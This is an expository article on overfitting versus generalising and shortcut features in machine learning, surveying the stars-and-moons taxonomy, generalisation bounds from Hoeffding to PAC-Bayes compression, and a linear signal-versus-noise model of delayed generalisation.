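# Overfitting features and generalising features: how a learner can fit its training data without learning the distribution

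## Four kinds of decision rule, and the tests that tell them apart

A model overfits when it fits its training examples in a way that does not carry over to new examples from the same source. A model that gets every training example right may rely on generalising features, which are properties whose link to the answer holds generally. It may also rely on overfitting features, which separate those particular examples by accident. The model's outputs on the training examples are the same either way, so those examples alone do not show which kind it relies on.

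*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines overfitting features as part of a taxonomy that sorts decision rules by the tests they pass. A decision rule is any mapping from inputs to outputs, for instance from images to the words "star" and "moon". Every trained neural network implements one. Understanding the taxonomy requires a few terms from statistical learning theory.

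### Samples, errors and tests

In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) introduce the vocabulary with the example of a newcomer to a Pacific island who has to predict from colour and softness which papayas taste good. The papayas the newcomer has already tried, each labelled "tasty" or "not tasty", form the training set. They are drawn from a distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of colour and softness that the market might offer. The newcomer does not know the distribution and sees only draws from it. These draws are usually assumed to be i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that every papaya comes from the same distribution and no draw influences another.

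Take a rule h, a training set of m examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), and a distribution D over inputs x with correct labels f(x). Then:

- training error = (number of training examples with h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ) / m
- population error = probability that h(x) ≠ f(x) for a fresh x from D
- generalisation gap = population error − training error

If the training error is zero, the gap simply equals the population error.

Nobody can compute the population error exactly, because D is unknown. Researchers estimate it with an i.i.d. test set, a random portion of the data that they set aside before training. The *Generalization* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* explains that the rule is already fixed when researchers evaluate it on the test set, so its error rate there is an ordinary, unbiased estimate of an average. The training error is biased because training selected the rule for its low error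 on those same examples. A rule with a population error of 5% makes about 50 mistakes on 1,000 test examples, with a standard deviation of about 7. Machine learning benchmarks rely on this split. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) says that researchers may do anything they like with the training set, and that models are ranked by their performance on the test set.

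Researchers who try many models and keep the one with the best test score begin to fit the test set too, so they usually hold out a separate validation set for such choices. They also use it for early stopping, which means ending training once the validation error has stopped falling for some number of epochs (passes through the training data). *The Secret Sharer* (2018) describes a typical case, in which a language model trained on a small dataset had a validation loss (a graded measure of error) that began to rise at epoch 16, although its training loss fell throughout. Another common remedy is weight decay, which adds a penalty on the size of the model's parameters to the training objective. According to Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning*, this penalty at its usual strengths is too weak to stop a deep network from fitting its training set exactly.

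### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues built a toy task to illustrate their taxonomy. Each image is 200 by 200 pixels and shows one white shape, either a star or a moon. The training set has 2,000 of each. Stars always appear in the top right or bottom left quarter, and moons always appear in the top left or bottom right. Moons are also smaller than stars.

Most conceivable rules fail on the training set itself. The paper's example is a rule that outputs "star" whenever the image contains a white pixel. The presence of a white pixel is an uninformative feature because every image contains one, so the rule always outputs "star" and is right half the time.

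A lookup table stores the 4,000 training images with their labels, returns the stored label when a new image matches one of them pixel for pixel, and returns "moon" for everything else. Its training error is zero. On fresh images from the same distribution it is right about half the time, because it calls every new star a moon. If one fresh image in ten exactly repeated a stored one, the score would rise to 55%, but the extra five points would come from the repeats, not from any difference between stars and moons. This is pure overfitting, because the only feature the table uses is the identity of each training image. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David construct the same rule for predicting whether a papaya is tasty from its colour and softness. If half of the probability is on tasty fruit and the two features vary continuously, the rule's population error is 1/2 however many papayas it has stored,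 because a finite set of exact points has zero probability. Such a table exists for any training set without contradictory labels, so a flexible enough learner can always reach zero training error on such a set. Deep networks are flexible enough to do so even when experimenters have assigned the labels at random.

Some rules solve both the training set and the i.i.d. test set. For this task, Geirhos and colleagues list classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels, and by location. All three are right on every image the distribution can produce, so no i.i.d. test, however large, can tell them apart. That requires an out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test set, whose examples come from a systematically different source. Geirhos and colleagues trained a three-layer fully connected network on the 4,000 images, and it classified new images of the same kind easily. But its accuracy fell from 100%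 in training to 51.0% on 2,000 images with the shapes placed anywhere on the canvas, because it had learned to classify by location. A feature like location, which works on i.i.d. tests but fails on o.o.d. tests, is a shortcut feature.

The remaining class contains the intended rule, which is the one the designers had in mind and works on both kinds of test. According to the paper, which rule counts as intended depends on who is judging. People classify the images by shape, but nothing in the training data indicates that shape is the right feature to use.

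The expected accuracies of the five rules follow from their definitions. In the last column, the stars and moons are positioned as in training, but their sizes vary so that both shapes have the same range of areas.

| Rule | Training set | I.i.d. test | Random positions | Random sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any white pixel means "star" | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Lookup table | 100% | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% |
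| Location | 100% | 100% | about 50% | 100% |
| Number of white pixels | 100% | 100% | 100% | about 50% |
| Shape | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The lookup table and the location rule have the same scores on the training set and on the images with random positions, so the fully connected network's scores on those two sets, 100% and 51.0%, don't show whether it overfitted or learned a shortcut. The i.i.d. test distinguishes the two. The table also shows that a good o.o.d. score can rule out one shortcut without ruling out others. Geirhos and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere on the canvas and then averages the results, so location is hard for it to use. It scored 100% with random positions, which rules out location, but a network that measured the white area would have scored the same.

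### What a high test score requires

According to Geirhos and colleagues, a model that is to do well on an i.i.d. test only has to learn a function that is approximately correct on a subset of the inputs that covers most of the probability. A model can meet this requirement without learning the task correctly.

Suppose a region A of the input space has probability 1 − δ, and a rule errs on at most a fraction ε of the draws that fall in A. Even if the rule is wrong on every input outside A, its population error is at most (1 − δ)ε + δ. With δ = 5% and ε = 1%, this bound is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 = 5.95%, so the rule scores at least about 94%. If it is perfect inside A, it scores at least 95%. For example, suppose one toy image in twenty shows its shape at the very edge of the canvas, and a network mislabels all of these images and only these. On 2,000 test images it makes about 100 mistakes, so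 it scores the same as a network that makes 100 mistakes scattered at random.

A failure of this sort may or may not be overfitting. About 200 of the 4,000 training images would show a shape at the edge. A network that gets only those wrong in training scores 95% there and 95% on the test. There is no gap between the scores, so it has failed to learn the rare case but has not overfitted. A network that has memorised the 200 images scores 100% in training but may still fail on every new image of that kind, which would also give it 95% on the test. Only comparing the test score with the training score distinguishes the two networks.

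In medical imaging, averages have concealed failures on rare cases. Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets that the dataset's labels did not distinguish. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), a classifier reached an accuracy of 0.89 on men with a high body-mass index but detected only about 10% of the positive cases among them. Accuracy was high despite these misses because positives were rare. Together with the reported specificity of 0.95 (the share of negative cases classified correctly), the two figures imply that roughly 7% of the group were positive.

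The region A can also be a tiny part of the input space. Even if every pixel is either black or white, there are 2^40,000 possible images. The training distribution gives nearly all of them zero probability, including every image with a star in the top left quarter. An i.i.d. test does not constrain what a rule does on these zero-probability images, which include some of the images with random positions.

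### No feature is overfitting in itself

Whether a rule overfits depends on the rule, the sample and the distribution together. Location is a generalising feature in the stars-and-moons data because the designers tied it to the label for every image. Suppose instead that they had placed both shapes at random on the canvas and used only four training images. Each shape would have an even chance of landing in a quarter that the location rule assigns to its class, so the rule would have a 1/16 chance of fitting all four images. If it did, location would be an overfitting feature, because the rule would be right on only half of all new images. With 4,000 training images, the chance of the rule fitting them all would be 1 in 2^4,000.

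Lookup tables do not always overfit. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, consider the task of recognising strings made of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. Their training set is all 31 strings of up to four symbols, including the empty string. A lookup table that accepts only 01 and 0011 is right on all of them. It also scores perfectly on any test drawn from the same 31 strings, because the training set covers the whole domain. It fails on 000111, which is outside that domain. If the training set had omitted 0011, a list of its positive strings would have contained only 01 and would have failed on an i.i.d. test as well.

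A rule can therefore store all its training data without overfitting. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of the nearest-neighbour rule, which keeps the entire training set and gives each new input the label of the closest stored one. Its training error is always zero, yet under mild conditions it converges to the best possible predictor as data accumulate. On the toy images, it would differ from the lookup table only in using a distance instead of an exact match. A new star would usually overlap most with a stored star near the same spot, and so get the right label. *Machine Learning Students Overfit to Overfitting* (2022), a survey of misconceptions seen in teaching, lists the belief that a training loss of zero means overfitting. It also lists the mistake of testing a model on images far from the training distribution and calling the failure overfitting.

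"Generalising" here means only succeeding on i.i.d. tests, so shortcut features count as generalising features. Geirhos and two co-authors write in The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a plain-language companion to the taxonomy, that i.i.d. testing requires only a weak form of generalisation. Accuracy can fall sharply outside the training distribution. Yang and colleagues trained a small language model to evaluate arithmetic expressions by writing out every step. It was right at least 99.6% of the time on held-out expressions whose written-out computations were no longer than those in training. It was right 9.7% of the time on computations more than five times the training limit, which is about what guessing among ten digits would give.

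What counts as a shortcut also depends on the o.o.d. test chosen, as the columns for random positions and random sizes indicate. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) derives this in a model with one stable signal and one shortcut whose correlation with the label varies between families of data. The same trained solution is harmless on a test family where the correlation stays high but does worse than chance on one where it reverses.

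Researchers have not settled on one formal definition either. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) calls a feature spurious if it carries information about the label that the core feature lacks during training, but carries none in deployment. Location in the toy task would not qualify, because shape already determines the label and location adds no information about it. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut by test results. Their definition counts location as a shortcut, and it has the practical advantage that researchers can check it by running the tests.

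### Mixed rules

The taxonomy puts each rule in a single class and treats each test as either solved or not. This suits the toy task, where scores are near 50% or 100%, but trained networks often combine features and score in between. Suppose a network uses location to classify the 90% of toy images where the shape sits well inside a quarter, and has memorised the training images among the other 10%. It scores 100% on the training images but about 95% on fresh ones, because it guesses on the other 10%. It relies on both a shortcut feature and overfitting features, and whether it has solved the i.i.d. test depends on the threshold chosen.

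Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, place networks on a scale instead of sorting them into classes. Their task is to tell coloured handwritten digits below 5 from the others, and colour is a possible shortcut. They take pairs of images that differ in colour but not in digit class, and pairs that differ in digit class but not in colour. For each group, they compare how often the network gives both images the same output with how often the true labels agree. The difference between the two groups yields a shortcut bias between 0 and 1. The network learned colour quickly, and the digit became dominant only later, so its position on the scale changed during training. However, the measure does not separate shortcuts from overfitting. Li and colleagues prove that, whenever a perfectly reliable core feature exists, any classifier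 with an accuracy strictly between 0 and 1, including the lookup table, has some shortcut feature by their definition.

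## Theory: when success on a sample carries over to the distribution

The lookup table and the location rule both classify every training image correctly, but only the location rule succeeds on new images drawn the same way. Learning theorists look for conditions under which low error on a sample guarantees low population error. These conditions depend largely on whether someone chose the rule before seeing the sample or because it fitted the sample.

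### A rule fixed in advance

Suppose someone writes down a rule before seeing any data, then draws n independent examples and counts its mistakes. Each example is a mistake with probability R, the population error, so the count behaves like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the error rate on the sample, R̂, is likely to stray from R:

P(|R̂ − R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

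Setting the right-hand side equal to a small probability δ and solving for t gives a margin that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

t = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

For 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, ln(2/δ) is about 3.69, and t = √(3.69/100,000) ≈ 0.006. The sample error therefore lies within about 0.6 percentage points of the population error. This holds for any distribution and any rule, however complicated, including an already trained network evaluated on an i.i.d. test set. With 10,000 test examples, the margin is about 1.4 points.

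The same calculation fails on the training set. For any one rule, at most 5% of possible samples are misleading, meaning that the rule's error rate on the sample falls outside the margin. But different rules have different misleading samples, and a learner that picks a rule because it fits the sample tends to pick one for which that sample is misleading.

If the labels of 20 examples come from tosses of a fair coin, a rule written down in advance matches all 20 with probability 2^−20, about one in a million. If a learner searches through 2^20 rules that each predict at random, independently of the others, at least one matches all 20 labels with probability about 63%. Such a rule has a training error of zero but a population error of 1/2, and whatever property of the inputs it uses is an overfitting feature.

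### Choosing from a finite class

One remedy is to require the margin to hold for every rule the learner might choose. Let H be a finite class of rules, fixed before anyone sees the data, and let |H| be their number. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the chance that any rule in H has a gap of t or more is at most |H| · 2 exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H satisfies

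|R − R̂| ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

Because the bound holds for all the rules at once, it holds for the chosen one, no matter how the learner chose it. In the coin example, the bound is 66 points, which is above the actual gap of 50.

The bound depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, so the class can be very large. For example, 2^1,000 rules can be described in exactly 1,000 bits each. That number has 302 digits, but its natural logarithm is only 693. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the bound for this class is √(696.8/100,000) ≈ 0.083, or about 8 percentage points.

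A network with 1.65 million parameters of 32 bits each takes 52.8 million bits to describe, and the same formula then gives a bound of about 19. An error rate can't exceed 1, so this bound guarantees nothing, and theorists call it vacuous. With 50,000 examples, the bound falls below 1 only for descriptions shorter than about 144,000 bits, or 2.9 bits per example. Listing the labels of a ten-class training set takes about 3.3 bits per example, so the formula gives no guarantee for a rule whose description is long enough to store every label. This is appropriate, since some such rules are lookup tables.

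### VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

For infinite classes, such as all straight lines in a plane, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension replaces the number of rules with a measure of how flexibly the class can label inputs. It is the largest k for which the class can label some set of k inputs in all 2^k possible ways. Straight lines can split three points at the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but they cannot split any four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. The resulting bound on the gap is roughly proportional to √(k/n), so it is useful when n is much larger than k and vacuous when k reaches n.

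Modern networks easily reach that point. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues constructed a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters that can produce any labelling of any n distinct inputs with d coordinates each. For 50,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, d is 3,072, so about 103,000 parameters are enough.

Rademacher complexity measures flexibility on the inputs actually in the sample. For rules that output +1 or −1, it is

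R̂ₙ(H) = E_σ [ sup_{h∈H} (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

Each σᵢ is a random label, +1 or −1 with equal probability. The supremum (sup) picks the rule in H that agrees best with these labels, and E_σ averages the result over all random labellings. A single fixed rule has complexity 0, because it agrees with random labels half the time on average. A class containing just the location rule and its reverse has complexity of about 0.004 on 50,000 inputs, and a class that can fit every labelling has complexity 1. In one standard form of the bound for two-class problems, the population error is at most the training error plus R̂ₙ(H) plus a small term, which is under 2 percentage points for 50,000 examples.

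Zhang and colleagues showed that this bound is useless for standard deep networks, because they can fit random labels exactly and so have a Rademacher complexity of about 1. One of their networks, with 1,649,402 parameters, reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with either the true labels or random ones. Without explicit regularisation, its test accuracy was about 86% after training on the true labels and 10% after training on random ones, so the gaps between training and test accuracy were about 14 and 90 points. A bound that depends only on the class of networks and the input images is the same in both cases. It must be at least 90 points to hold for the random labels, so it cannot explain the gap of 14 for the true ones.

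Zhang and colleagues extended the argument to uniform stability, which measures how much the learned function can change when one training example is replaced. It depends only on the training algorithm, not on the labels, so it cannot distinguish the two cases either.

### Counting only what training finds

Training reaches only some of the functions a network could compute, so a bound might become useful if it covered only those. Several groups tried to build such a bound by replacing the number of parameters with the size of the weights or the distance the weights move during training.

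Nagarajan and Kolter found in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) that bounds of this kind can get worse with more training data. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, updating the weights after each example and stopping once 99% of the training examples were classified correctly by a fixed margin. With n training examples, the test error fell in proportion to n^−0.43, but the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68 because the weights moved further when there were more examples. At these rates, ten times as much data divides the test error by 2.7 and multiplies the bound by at least 4.8. The bounds scaled better with n when each update used a larger batch of examples.

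Nagarajan and Kolter then proved a limit on the underlying technique, uniform convergence, which requires the gap to be small for every function in a class at once. They made this requirement as weak as possible by including only the functions that the training algorithm outputs. Their simplest example is a linear classifier. Each input has a few signal coordinates, equal to 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector with squared length 1/n. It also has D nuisance coordinates z, where D is much larger than n. These are random noise unrelated to the label, with a total squared length of about 32.

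One step of gradient descent from zero gives the signal coordinates the weights 2nu and the nuisance coordinates the weights Σᵢ yᵢzᵢ. The classifier's output is the sum of two contributions:

- The signal contributes 2nu · 2yu = 4y on every example.
- The noise contributes about 32y on a training example, because that example's own z is part of the weights.
- On a fresh example the noise contributes a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 32√(n/D), which is about 1 if D = 1,000n.

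The output is therefore about 36y on training examples and 4y ± 1 on fresh ones. The classifier is almost always right on both, even though eight-ninths of its output on a training example comes from chance matches between noise and labels.

Reversing the sign of every z in the training set changes the outputs to about 4y − 32y = −28y, so the classifier gets every example in this altered sample wrong. The altered sample is exactly as probable as the original because the noise is symmetric. A uniform convergence bound may fail on a small share δ of possible samples, but that share is too small to contain all the altered ones. The bound must therefore cover a function with a population error near 0 and a sample error of 1, which makes it nearly vacuous.

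Nagarajan and Kolter found the same pattern in a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error fell as they added training data. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network got all the new points wrong. They conjecture that deep networks learn a boundary that is simple overall but has many small distortions near the training examples, in regions of low probability, where they hardly affect the population error.

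The result concerns two-sided bounds, which cover samples that make a function look too bad as well as those that make it look too good. It would not apply to a purely one-sided bound, although it does apply to the usual PAC-Bayes bounds in these examples. It also leaves open whether uniform convergence could work for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

### Bounds from compression

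Another response to the random-label argument is to weight the rules in a class unequally. Before seeing the data, the theorist gives each rule h a prior probability P(h) and divides the allowed failure probability δ among the rules in proportion to P(h). The term ln|H| in the finite-class bound then becomes ln(1/P(h)), which depends on the rule the learner chooses. One choice is P(h) = 2^−L, where L is the length of h in bits under a code fixed in advance. A network that compresses to 1,000 bits then gets the 8-point bound, even if other networks in the class need 50 million bits.

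PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") generalise this to a predictor that draws its rule at random from a distribution Q, which the learner may choose after seeing the data. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, give a common form, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

average R under Q ≤ average R̂ under Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1) )

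KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q has moved from the prior. If Q is a single rule, it equals ln(1/P(h)).

In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy used this method to obtain the first non-vacuous bound for a deep network. The bound was 16.1%, for a network with random noise in its weights, trained on a two-class version of MNIST. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) gave a bound for ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, but describes its bounds as far from tight.

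Lotfi and colleagues compressed networks much further. They trained only a small set of numbers that shift all the weights together along randomly chosen directions, then rounded each number to one of a few values and encoded the results. Their best MNIST network was 0.38 kilobytes, or about 3,000 bits. With 60,000 training examples, the finite-class formula would add about 13 percentage points to the training error for a description of that length. They used a sharper inequality and got a bound of 11.6%, including the training error.

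This bound depends on the labels, unlike one based on Rademacher complexity. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the labels of CIFAR-10, heavily compressed networks could no longer fit the data. Networks large enough to fit the shuffled labels took more bits to store than the training data, and all the bounds rose to 100%.

These bounds apply to the compressed network, not to the original network a practitioner would normally train. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) bounds the original network's error by comparing it with a simpler surrogate network that has a good bound. The original can be wrong only where the surrogate is wrong or where the two disagree, and measuring disagreement takes only unlabelled examples. If the surrogate's error is at most 12% and the two disagree on at most 5% of inputs, the original's error is at most 17%. *Escaping Parameter Space*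 (2026) also uses unlabelled inputs to bound unmodified networks, and its bounds are even lower.

| Bound on population error | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Network covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random, for comparison | 90% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | none |
| *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* | 46% | 100% | 100% | 96.5% | compressed |
| Lotfi and colleagues | 11.6% | 58.2% | 94.6% | 93.5% | compressed |
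| Bazinet and colleagues | – | 17.4% | – | – | unmodified |
| *Escaping Parameter Space* | 2.6% | 12.4% | 44.6% | – | unmodified |

Lotfi and colleagues also obtained bounds of 16.6% on CIFAR-10 and 40.9% on ImageNet by training the prior on part of the training data and computing the bound on the rest. They argue that such bounds explain little, because nearly all the learning happens while the prior is being trained, a stage the bound does not cover. The result is close to an ordinary Hoeffding bound on held-out data.

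Bounds that measure complexity through the weights can still be far too loose. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) compares five small image networks with about 100,000 to 4.2 million parameters. The largest had the lowest test error, 0.8%, but the highest weight-based PAC-Bayes bound, 947%. The paper's alternative, which measures complexity in the space of the data, gave bounds between 8.8% and 10.3% for all five.

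### Bounds for language models

Language models have far more parameters than image classifiers, but they also train on far more data. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) studied the open Pythia language models after they had trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They measured loss in nats per token, and guessing uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000 gives a loss of ln(50,000) ≈ 11 nats. For a typical model stored at 3 bits per parameter, the training loss is about 2 nats and their bound on the gap is about 1.8. This guarantees a loss of at most about 3.8 nats for the rounded model with slightly smoothed predictions, well below the loss from guessing.

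The bound also improved as the models grew. However, it covers only new draws of the next token after the same preceding text, and does not directly bound the loss on new documents. Earlier bounds for whole documents required compressing the models more than a hundredfold, which Finzi and colleagues say severely degraded them.

Fine-tuning allows a tighter guarantee, because only the change to the model needs describing. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked with a 4-billion-parameter model. They first trained a teacher by rewarding answers that a program could check, in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They then transferred the teacher's skills to a copy of the original model whose update they could compress heavily. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points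 below the copy's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's.

The theorem requires the original model to be independent of the fine-tuning examples. Zhu and colleagues used public datasets, so the guarantee would be weaker than it appears if the original model had already trained on some of the same questions.

### Tight bounds and explanations

A labelled test set usually measures population error better than any of these bounds, since 10,000 examples give a margin of 1.4 points. The bounds are interesting mainly because they might explain why networks generalise. In *Position*, a paper on the fragility of such measures, Zhang and Louis (2025) argue that a tight bound need not explain this. They examined the compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues as the training set grew. The term for the network's complexity stayed almost flat, while the compressed network's training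 error was large and rose towards its test error. Much of the tightness therefore came from the compressed network's failure to fit its training data, whereas ordinary networks fit theirs almost perfectly.

Zhang and Louis had more success with a bound based on the probability that randomly chosen weights produce a function that fits the training set. It correctly ranked MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of clothing images by difficulty. But they computed it with an approximation that leaves out how networks learn new features during training.

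Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, measure complexity from the training process. They train a network on growing portions of the data and add up its loss on each new block before training on that block. They then subtract the final network's loss on the whole training set. Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, this difference had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalisation gap. Some correlation is expected, because the loss on a block before the network trains on it is a held-out loss. Their theorem bounds the error on a fixed, finite test set, not the population error, and one of its conditions fails when a network memorises strongly.

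### What a bound implies about features

A non-vacuous bound limits how far a network can depend on overfitting features. A network with a population error of at most 12.4% classifies at least 87.6% of fresh examples correctly, which a lookup table of past images could not do on a varied set of photographs. The network may still have memorised its rare or mislabelled training examples. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, chance matches even supply most of the output on every training example.

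A vacuous bound is not evidence of overfitting. On CIFAR-10, *Escaping Parameter Space* gives fully connected networks a bound above 95%, although their test error is 44%.

A bound also cannot show which generalising features a network uses. In the stars-and-moons task, neither a bound nor an i.i.d. test can distinguish a network that uses location from one that uses shape. A bound based on description length may even be tighter for the shortcut, location. If the location rule takes 100 bits to write down and a rule for recognising shapes takes 1,000, then with 4,000 training images the finite-class formula limits the gap between training error and error on the distribution to about 10 percentage points for location and 30 for shape.

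The same limit applies to bounds that count features instead of weights. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bases its bound on the number of active features in a dictionary that describes a language model's internal activity. For GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, the measured loss was 7.4 bits per token. The bound was 14.8, just below the 15.6 for guessing. About 24,400 of the dictionary's 24,576 features were active, and the bound counts any shortcut features among them the same way as the intended ones.

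All these guarantees apply only to fresh examples from the training distribution. Zhu and colleagues extend them to a different distribution by using labelled examples from it. If those examples played no part in choosing the model, the term for the model's description length disappears from the bound, and Hoeffding's inequality for a fixed rule applies again.

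## Theory: a linear model in which signal competes with noise

Most of the output of Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier on training examples came from chance matches with noise, but it still classified fresh examples correctly. Other linear models fit noise in much the same way and misclassify fresh examples. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) analyses one that is simple enough to solve, and shows how training splits the fit between one generalising feature and many overfitting ones.

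### One core feature, many nuisance features

Each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has d + 1 coordinates. The first coordinate, the core feature, equals εy, where ε is a small positive number such as 0.01. The other d coordinates, written z, are nuisance features drawn from a standard normal distribution, independently of each other and of the label. The core feature determines the label, but at ε = 0.01 it is about a hundred times smaller than a typical nuisance feature.

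The model's output is

f(x) = uv · εy + w · z = θy + w · z, where θ = εuv

and its prediction is the sign of f(x). Training adjusts the numbers u and v and the d nuisance weights w to reduce the average squared difference between f(x) and y. The core weight θ depends on a product of two parameters, as it would in a small two-layer network.

The prediction is right when θ + y(w · z) is positive. On a fresh example, the second term is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation ‖w‖, the length of the vector w. Therefore

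test accuracy = Φ(θ / ‖w‖)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. If θ = 0, the accuracy is 50%. If θ = 0.5 and ‖w‖ = 0.5, it is 84%, and if θ = 1 and ‖w‖ = 0.5, it is 98%. (The paper prints its definitions of training and test accuracy the wrong way round, but this formula is correct.)

The formula does not apply to training examples, because training chose w to make w · z agree with their labels.

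### Fitting labels with noise

To fit n training labels with the nuisance features alone, w must satisfy w · zᵢ = yᵢ for every example i, which gives n linear equations in d unknowns. When d is at least n, random nuisance features make the equations independent with probability 1, so a solution exists for any set of labels, including random ones. When d is below n, there are more equations than unknowns, and even the best w leaves about 1 − d/n of the squared error. With 400 examples and 360 nuisance features, one of the paper's settings, about 10% remains.

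Accuracy only requires the right signs, so it can be high well before d reaches n. Gning and Dohmatob derive a formula for the training accuracy that the nuisance features produce early on. If θ starts near zero, this accuracy is about 63% when d/n is 0.1, 84% when it is 0.5, and 99.9% when it is 0.9. Test accuracy is close to 50% in all three cases.

### A fast phase and a slow phase

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. The nuisance features have a typical size of 1, so their weights change quickly, while u and v change slowly because the core feature has size ε. During the fast phase, θ barely moves and the nuisance weights settle at their best fit to (1 − θ)y, the part of each label that the core feature does not yet supply.

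In the slow phase, the remaining error drives the core weight. Without weight decay, θ follows a logistic curve:

dθ/dt = 2ε (1 − d/n) θ (1 − θ)

The factor 1 − d/n is there because the nuisance weights have already removed the rest of the error. With 360 nuisance features and 400 examples, they slow the learning of the core feature tenfold. As θ grows, less of each label is left for the nuisance weights to fit, so they shrink. In this setting, ‖w‖ is about 3(1 − θ), which gives the following accuracies:

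| Core weight θ | ‖w‖ | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | over 99.9% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 100% | 63% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 100% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 100% | 99.9% |

Training accuracy is almost the same in every row, so we can't tell from it how far the model has learned the core feature. A model that has learned the feature halfway still gets 37% of new examples wrong.

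The delay is inversely proportional to ε. When θ starts at 0.1, the theory predicts that test accuracy reaches 95% after about 1,900 units of time for ε = 0.01 and about 190 for ε = 0.1. The times measured in the paper's simulations agreed with these predictions. The pattern resembles grokking, the delayed generalisation that some real networks show.

### When weight decay causes overfitting

Too much weight decay worsens overfitting in this model, although weight decay is a standard remedy for it. Weight decay adds (λ/2)(u² + v² + ‖w‖²) to the training objective. If ε = 0.01, raising θ to 1 requires uv = 100. The penalty is smallest when u = v = 10, which makes u² + v² equal to 200. The nuisance weights that fit the labels alone have a squared length of only about 9. The penalty therefore falls mostly on the core feature.

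Gning and Dohmatob show that when d is below n, the core weight ends up near 1 − β, where β = λ / (ε(1 − d/n)), or at zero if β is 1 or more. With 400 examples, 360 nuisance features and ε = 0.01:

- λ = 0.0001 gives θ ≈ 0.9 and a test accuracy of about 99.9%.
- λ = 0.0005 gives θ ≈ 0.5 and a test accuracy of about 63%.
- λ = 0.001 gives θ ≈ 0 and a test accuracy of about 50%, although training accuracy is still about 99.9%.

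λ = 0.001 is harmless when the signal is ten times as strong, because β is then only 0.1. Without weight decay, the model eventually generalises at either signal strength.

### More nuisance features than examples

When d exceeds n, the nuisance weights can fit every label exactly in the fast phase, which leaves no error to change the core weight. θ then stays close to its starting value unless weight decay is used, in which case it shrinks towards zero and test accuracy falls to 50%. Training for longer does not help, but adding examples does, because once n exceeds d the nuisance features can no longer fit all the labels.

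The harm nuisance weights do to test accuracy depends on their length. When d is below n, the best-fitting weights have a squared length of about d/(n − d). When d is above n, many choices of weights fit the labels exactly, and the shortest has a squared length of about n/(d − n). The next table assumes 400 examples and a core weight fixed at 0.5, with nuisance weights that fit the other half of each label as well as possible.

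| Nuisance features | ‖w‖ | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.17 | 99.9% |
| 200 | 0.5 | 84% |
| 360 | 1.5 | 63% |
| 395 | about 4.5 | about 54% |
| 440 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 800 | 0.5 | 84% |
| 4,000 | 0.17 | 99.9% |

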